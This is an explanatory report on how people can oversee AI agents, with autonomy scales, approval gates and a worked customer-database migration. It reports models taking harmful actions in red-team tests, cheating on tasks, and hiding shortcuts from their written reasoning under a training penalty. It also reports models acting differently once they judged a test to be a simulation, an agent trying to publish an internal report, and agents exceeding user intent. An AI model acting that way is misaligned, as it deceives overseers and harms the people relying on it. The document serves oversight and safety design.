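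These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the models were told to attack something and the safeguards that normally block such attacks were off. Two later models also did better in a simulated version of the test, taking a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As cheating becomes rarer, a person watching for it may stop looking.

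### A readable record can mislead

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a supervisor who can't follow every action might read that instead. A training run at Google shows how this can go wrong. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without doing the work, reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

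| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A supervisor who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was growing. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and the total grew by the same 26%. By the end it would take 126, with about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to about 80.

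In a comparable run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small training run, and the model never became a product. Reading the reasoning was still useful at the end, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But a supervisor can't tell from the reasoning alone how many shortcuts it leaves out.

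### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

AI agents can act faster than a person can press a stop button. The saw in the pipe job takes four seconds to reach the next pipe, but a command can delete a folder before anyone has finished reading it. To oversee a single command, a person therefore has to review it before it runs, at an approval gate where the agent waits for permission, or undo the damage afterwards.

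Pausing an AI agent and reversing its actions are often easier than with a robot. A paused robot can sag, lose its balance or leave a patient bleeding. A paused software agent doesn't pose these dangers, although stopping it halfway through a database update can cause trouble. Programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code, so they can review an agent's edits and reverse them. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

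That is still about 8,000 actions. At the same rate, an agent that takes 500 actions on a long task would take four irreversible ones on average, and some could be very harmful. Inside Anthropic, the automatic check stopped an agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. Deleting the report later wouldn't have helped if somebody had already copied it.

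Rehearsal is also cheaper in software, since a company can copy a database far more easily than TEPCO can build a full-size replica of a reactor opening. But an AI model, unlike a pipe, might behave differently in a replica. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system. Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation during the original incident, when the system was real.

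Twelve hundred copies of a model can share one fault, like a fleet of robots with the same software, and they can also cooperate. If the checker is a related model, it may have the same blind spots. But copying also helps investigators, who can restart a copied agent just before its mistake, change one fact and see what happens, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can't do this with a human crew, such as the one that assembled the pipes in the wrong order at Fukushima.

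An AI agent can also describe its work persuasively when the work is wrong, whereas a robot's faulty sensor may give a wrong reading but no reasons to believe it. Anyone checking an agent should therefore look at what changed in the files or accounts as well as at the agent's summary.

Evidence from programming may not apply to other work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument or a medical recommendation may take as much expertise as producing it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, so less is known about agents in fields where their errors are harder to spot.

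### Does human review add anything?

The case against human oversight is strong for routine approvals. In the test with planted commands, people caught six in 1,053 that the automatic check had not already blocked. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that the person in the loop is not working as a meaningful safeguard. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, because it says they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company would benefit from looser rules, but its figures support this point. Routine approvals can even do harm if they let managers blame the person who clicked "approve".

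The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking for constant approval doesn't work but points out that the automatic check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

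Those misses are a good argument for keeping people involved. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a colleague's work. The user knows what they meant and could clarify it in seconds if asked.

People also seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the difference doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous ones. It does show that the same people who approve nearly all individual requests often reject plans.

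Asking people for approval less often would also give them more time for each decision. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible. Approving all 1,000 at five seconds each would take 83 minutes, and few people would still be reading the requests by the end. Approving only the eight irreversible ones at two minutes each would take 16 minutes. The EU's rules on human oversight seem compatible with this, since they require that people can understand and stop a system, not that they approve every step.

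This approach relies on software to pick out the eight. If the software wrongly labels a deletion as reversible, nobody is asked about it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its experiment didn't test that kind of review. A fairer test would have programmers work on a project they care about and would plant a dangerous command among ten important requests instead of a hundred routine ones.

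## Choosing an oversight level for an AI agent, step by step

If people will approve only an agent's most important actions, someone has to decide which actions those are before the agent starts. Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy that could help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea vehicles, but for AI agents it uses a newer scale based on what the user does.

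### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed that scale.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, and waits for approval of anything it suggests | Plan and run the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
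| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Level 1 is closest to teleoperation and shared control, and Levels 2 to 4 are mostly supervised control. Level 5 is autonomous operation unless someone follows the log closely enough to press the switch in time.

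Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one do a simple job alone. A company that buys a better model therefore doesn't have to supervise it less. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. An agent that can use only a calculator could run unattended all day without much risk. What an agent can access may often matter more than its autonomy level. For example, a Level 3 agent with an administrator's password can do more damage to a database than a Level 5 agent that can only read it.

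The same level name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. On one scale of agents' roles, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent runs the job. Level numbers can mislead too. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its levels from 0 to 4, so Level 4 is the top of its scale. Whichever scale a company uses, it should state in its instructions what the agent may do.

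### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. If developers write all the functions an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new functions might find a route that the developers didn't think to block.

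The evidence comes from research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, so it shows how things could go wrong but not how often. In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. This incident is a good argument for giving people independent information.

Their definition also leaves some doubt about which agents they oppose. Their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which would include ordinary programming agents. The definition in their text is narrower and would exclude a programming agent working within limits it can't change. The narrower version is easier to defend, since few companies would want an agent that can rewrite its own limits.

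Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and argue that people should always keep some control, though they mention the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error. Feng and colleagues allow two exceptions: when information is so complex that people would only add mistakes, and when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.

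The case for wider autonomy is strongest where people can check the work before anyone relies on it, as they often can with software. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and better models could explain both changes. The figures suggest that people can intervene less without getting worse results, at least in programming, but they don't apply to actions that cause harm before anyone can check them.

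Microsoft plans to train its models to accept control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, would require the company's own models never to resist correction or shutdown. Models would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). They could not expand their goals on their own, and any agents they delegate work to would have to honour shutdown too (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it for models from 2027 (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

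A model that accepts shutdown is better than one that resists it, but someone still has to notice the problem in time, and training may also fail. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) assume that their agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by itself or because someone has planted instructions in the data it reads. They warn that an agent can bypass any control it can reach, so they put the limits in the software around the model.

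### The procedure

The procedure for robots needs only a few changes for an agent:

1. List everything the agent can read, change, send or delete, including through scripts it writes and other agents it starts.
2. Mark the irreversible actions.
3. Estimate how long a person would have to notice an error in each action and stop it.
4. Choose a mode for each step of the job.
5. Remove any access that the step doesn't need.
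6. Rehearse the stop on a copy.
7. Review the record, and compare it with what has actually changed.
8. Write down what evidence would widen or narrow the agent's autonomy.

For the second step, a company could start with guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued in May 2026 (ASIS International, *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities*). The agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records (TechInformed). They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

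Mehta and Agarwal agree, but point out that someone who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Limiting the agent's access is often the easier safeguard, because nobody has to stay alert to enforce it.

More actions are safe to leave to the agent when mistakes can be undone, but an action counts as reversible only if someone has tested reversing it. Nextgov's *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience* (2025) recommends that government agencies be able to trace each change to the instruction behind it and roll back files, databases and settings.

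### Moving a customer database

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to move the records of two million customers to a new database. The agent will copy them in 400 batches of 5,000, one batch every nine seconds.

| Step | Can the company undo an error? | Time to stop it | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old database | Not if data leaks | Under a second | Autonomous operation, with read-only access and no internet |
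| Write the script | Yes, by editing it | Hours | Autonomous operation in a separate workspace |
| Test it on a copy | Yes, by making a new copy | Minutes | Autonomous operation; a person judges the result |
| Run it live | Yes, while the old database is still in use | 9 seconds per batch | Supervised control with approval gates |
| Delete the old data | No | Under a second | Teleoperation: a person dictates the exact command |

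An agent that can read customer records and use the internet can leak those records, even though reading them changes nothing. It can safely read them unattended if it has no outside connection.

Writing the script is also low-risk, as long as the workspace can't connect to the live database. A person should still read the conversion rules before the test. Suppose the old database marks customers who refuse marketing, and the new one marks customers who accept it. A script that copies the mark unchanged would sign up everyone who had refused. The script would run without an error message, so only someone who knew what the two fields meant would spot the mistake.

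The test needs a copy of the real data, because invented data would lack the oddities of an old database, such as two customers who share an email address. The copy needs the same protection against leaks as the original. A separate program that the agent can't edit should then compare every converted record with the original. Checking a few records by hand isn't enough, because if the script garbles 1% of all records, a person who checks 20 has an 18% chance of finding a bad one and would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance. But the program can't catch the marketing mistake if it uses the same wrong rule as the script.

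During the live run, the old database stays intact and in use, so the company can throw away a bad batch and copy it again. But a batch could have side effects that the company can't undo. For example, if the new database sends a welcome email whenever it gains a customer, each batch sends 5,000 emails. The test would reveal this only if the test copy recorded the emails it would have sent.

The riskiest part of the run may be the end, when the company changes one setting to switch its website to the new database. Someone could reverse that setting in a minute, but orders placed after the switch would exist only in the new database. At 500 orders an hour, switching back after two days would mean transferring 24,000 orders to the old one. The team should therefore practise switching back with new orders in the system, and decide beforehand how late it could still do so.

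Deletion should wait until the new database has worked for, say, 30 days and someone has restored a backup. Privacy law may prevent the company from keeping the old data much longer than it needs to. The agent could run the delete command just as well as a person, but that would save only a minute, and the agent would need permission to delete customer records. If a person runs the command, the agent never needs that permission. People can also delete the wrong database, so a second person should check its name before the command runs.

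### How much can one person review?

The time a reviewer needs is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If someone had to approve all 400 batches in the hour-long live run, at 20 seconds each, the review would take

$$400 \times 20\ \text{seconds} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 133\ \text{minutes}$$

One person can't do 133 minutes of review in an hour. To keep up, they would have to approve a batch every nine seconds without a break. Three people could share the work, but each would still get about 133 nearly identical requests an hour.

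The company could instead use twelve gates: one before the run, ten during it and one before the website switches over. Reviewing them would take 4 minutes in total at 20 seconds each, or 24 minutes at two minutes each, which is more realistic for reading a report. At the slower pace, one person could supervise two such agents but not three, since two would already need 48 minutes of review an hour.

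| Review plan for one hour | Requests | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch | 400 | 20 seconds | 133 minutes |
| Twelve gates, quick look | 12 | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Twelve gates, proper review | 12 | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| A gate after every tenth batch | 40 | 2 minutes | 80 minutes |

The agent also has to wait at each gate. If the reviewer takes five minutes to respond each time, the waits add an hour to the job, so it makes sense to schedule the run for when the reviewer is free.

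With ten evenly spaced gates during the run, a fault that the comparison program misses could affect 200,000 customers before anyone looks. A gate after every tenth batch would reduce that to 50,000, but would need more review than one person can do. It is better to keep ten gates and place most of them early, because every batch goes through the same script and most faults should appear early. The company could put gates after batches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 400. A fault in the first batch would then affect only 5,000 customers before the first review.

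The drawback is that a rare fault could spread through 144 batches, or 720,000 customers, between the last two gates. Randomly mixing old and new customers in each batch makes this less likely, because an oddity that affects many customers will probably appear in the first few batches.

Each gate should show how many customers' records the agent has copied, what mismatches the comparison program found, and any changes to the script since the last gate, so that the reviewer has a basis for deciding whether to continue.

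### How the plan can fail

The reviewer may stop reading. If a report takes two minutes to read and the log shows approvals within a second, the company's twelve gates aren't providing real oversight. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a Level 4 agent on their scale is about as risky as a Level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

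Forcing the reviewer to wait before clicking won't help much, because people can wait without reading. Asking for a figure from the report, such as the number of mismatches, at least makes them open it. Planting an error in the report is a better test of whether they read it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting the agent's code, because this is cheaper and safer than running the agent, but the code can show only that an approval step exists, not whether the reviewer reads the report.

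Mitchell and colleagues warn that harmless steps can also add up to harm. Suppose the agent makes a temporary copy of the customer table to speed up the work, then later moves its temporary files to a shared folder to free up space. Both actions are allowed, but a contractor has access to that folder, so two million customer records are now open to an outsider. A reviewer who judged each action separately could reasonably have approved both. Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible has the same limitation, because the company analysed each action in isolation.

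Such combinations are easier to see in the result than in the list of actions. At the end of each day, someone can list every copy of the data, every account with access to it and every setting that differs from the day before. If the plan doesn't explain an item on that list, someone needs to find the reason for it before the agent continues.

A stop can leave the data only partly moved. If someone halts the run after batch 173, the new database holds 865,000 customers and lacks the other 1,135,000. This does little harm while the website still uses the old database, but if the website has already switched to the new one, more than half the customers can't log in. If the stop comes in the middle of a batch, a careless restart could also copy some customers twice.

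A transaction, a standard database feature, saves either all the changes in a group or none of them. If each batch is one transaction and the script records which batches it has finished, it can restart at batch 174. A rehearsal should also check that everything stops, because the script may keep running on the database server after the agent has shut down. Microsoft's code wouldn't stop the script, which isn't an AI model. The reliable way to stop it is to end the script and cancel its password from an account the agent can't access. The team could test this on the copy at 20 random moments and measure how long after each stop the last change arrives.

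The reviewer may also lose the ability to do the work. After a year of approving migrations, they might be able to repeat the agent's explanation of a script but not say what the script will do. The company can test this by showing the reviewer an unusual customer record and asking what it will look like after conversion. If the reviewer can't answer, someone else should approve the live run. Feng and colleagues suggest that a Level 2 agent could leave some tasks to the user to preserve their skills. The reviewer could write the conversion rules for one table in each migration and repair a damaged batch on the copy by hand.

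### When to give the agent more freedom

The company should settle the evidence for changing the plan before the first run, since afterwards it will be tempting to treat any run without a disaster as proof that the gates are unnecessary. Its rules might be:

| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten migrations in which no gate found a fault that the comparison program had missed | Halve the gates during the live run |
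| The reviewer approves a planted error | Change the reviewer or the report before the next live run |
| The agent tries to get access that it doesn't have | Suspend its live access until someone has explained the attempt |
| A new model, tool or type of database | Restore all the gates and repeat the tests |

Ten clean migrations are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true fault rate of up to 26% per migration. Their 4,000 clean batches don't count as 4,000 separate tests, because batches that share a script also share its faults. Halving the gates is still reasonable because the company can copy a bad batch again.

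The last rule resembles the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To find the level, they suggest having the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, which may be less than it needs to work safely, since an agent could move every record correctly but also leave a copy in the contractor's folder.

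None of the rules lets the agent delete the old data. The company would need about 3,000 deletions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the agent would delete the wrong data less than once in 1,000 attempts. At one migration a week, that would take nearly 58 years, and letting the agent do the deletion would save a person only one minute per migration.
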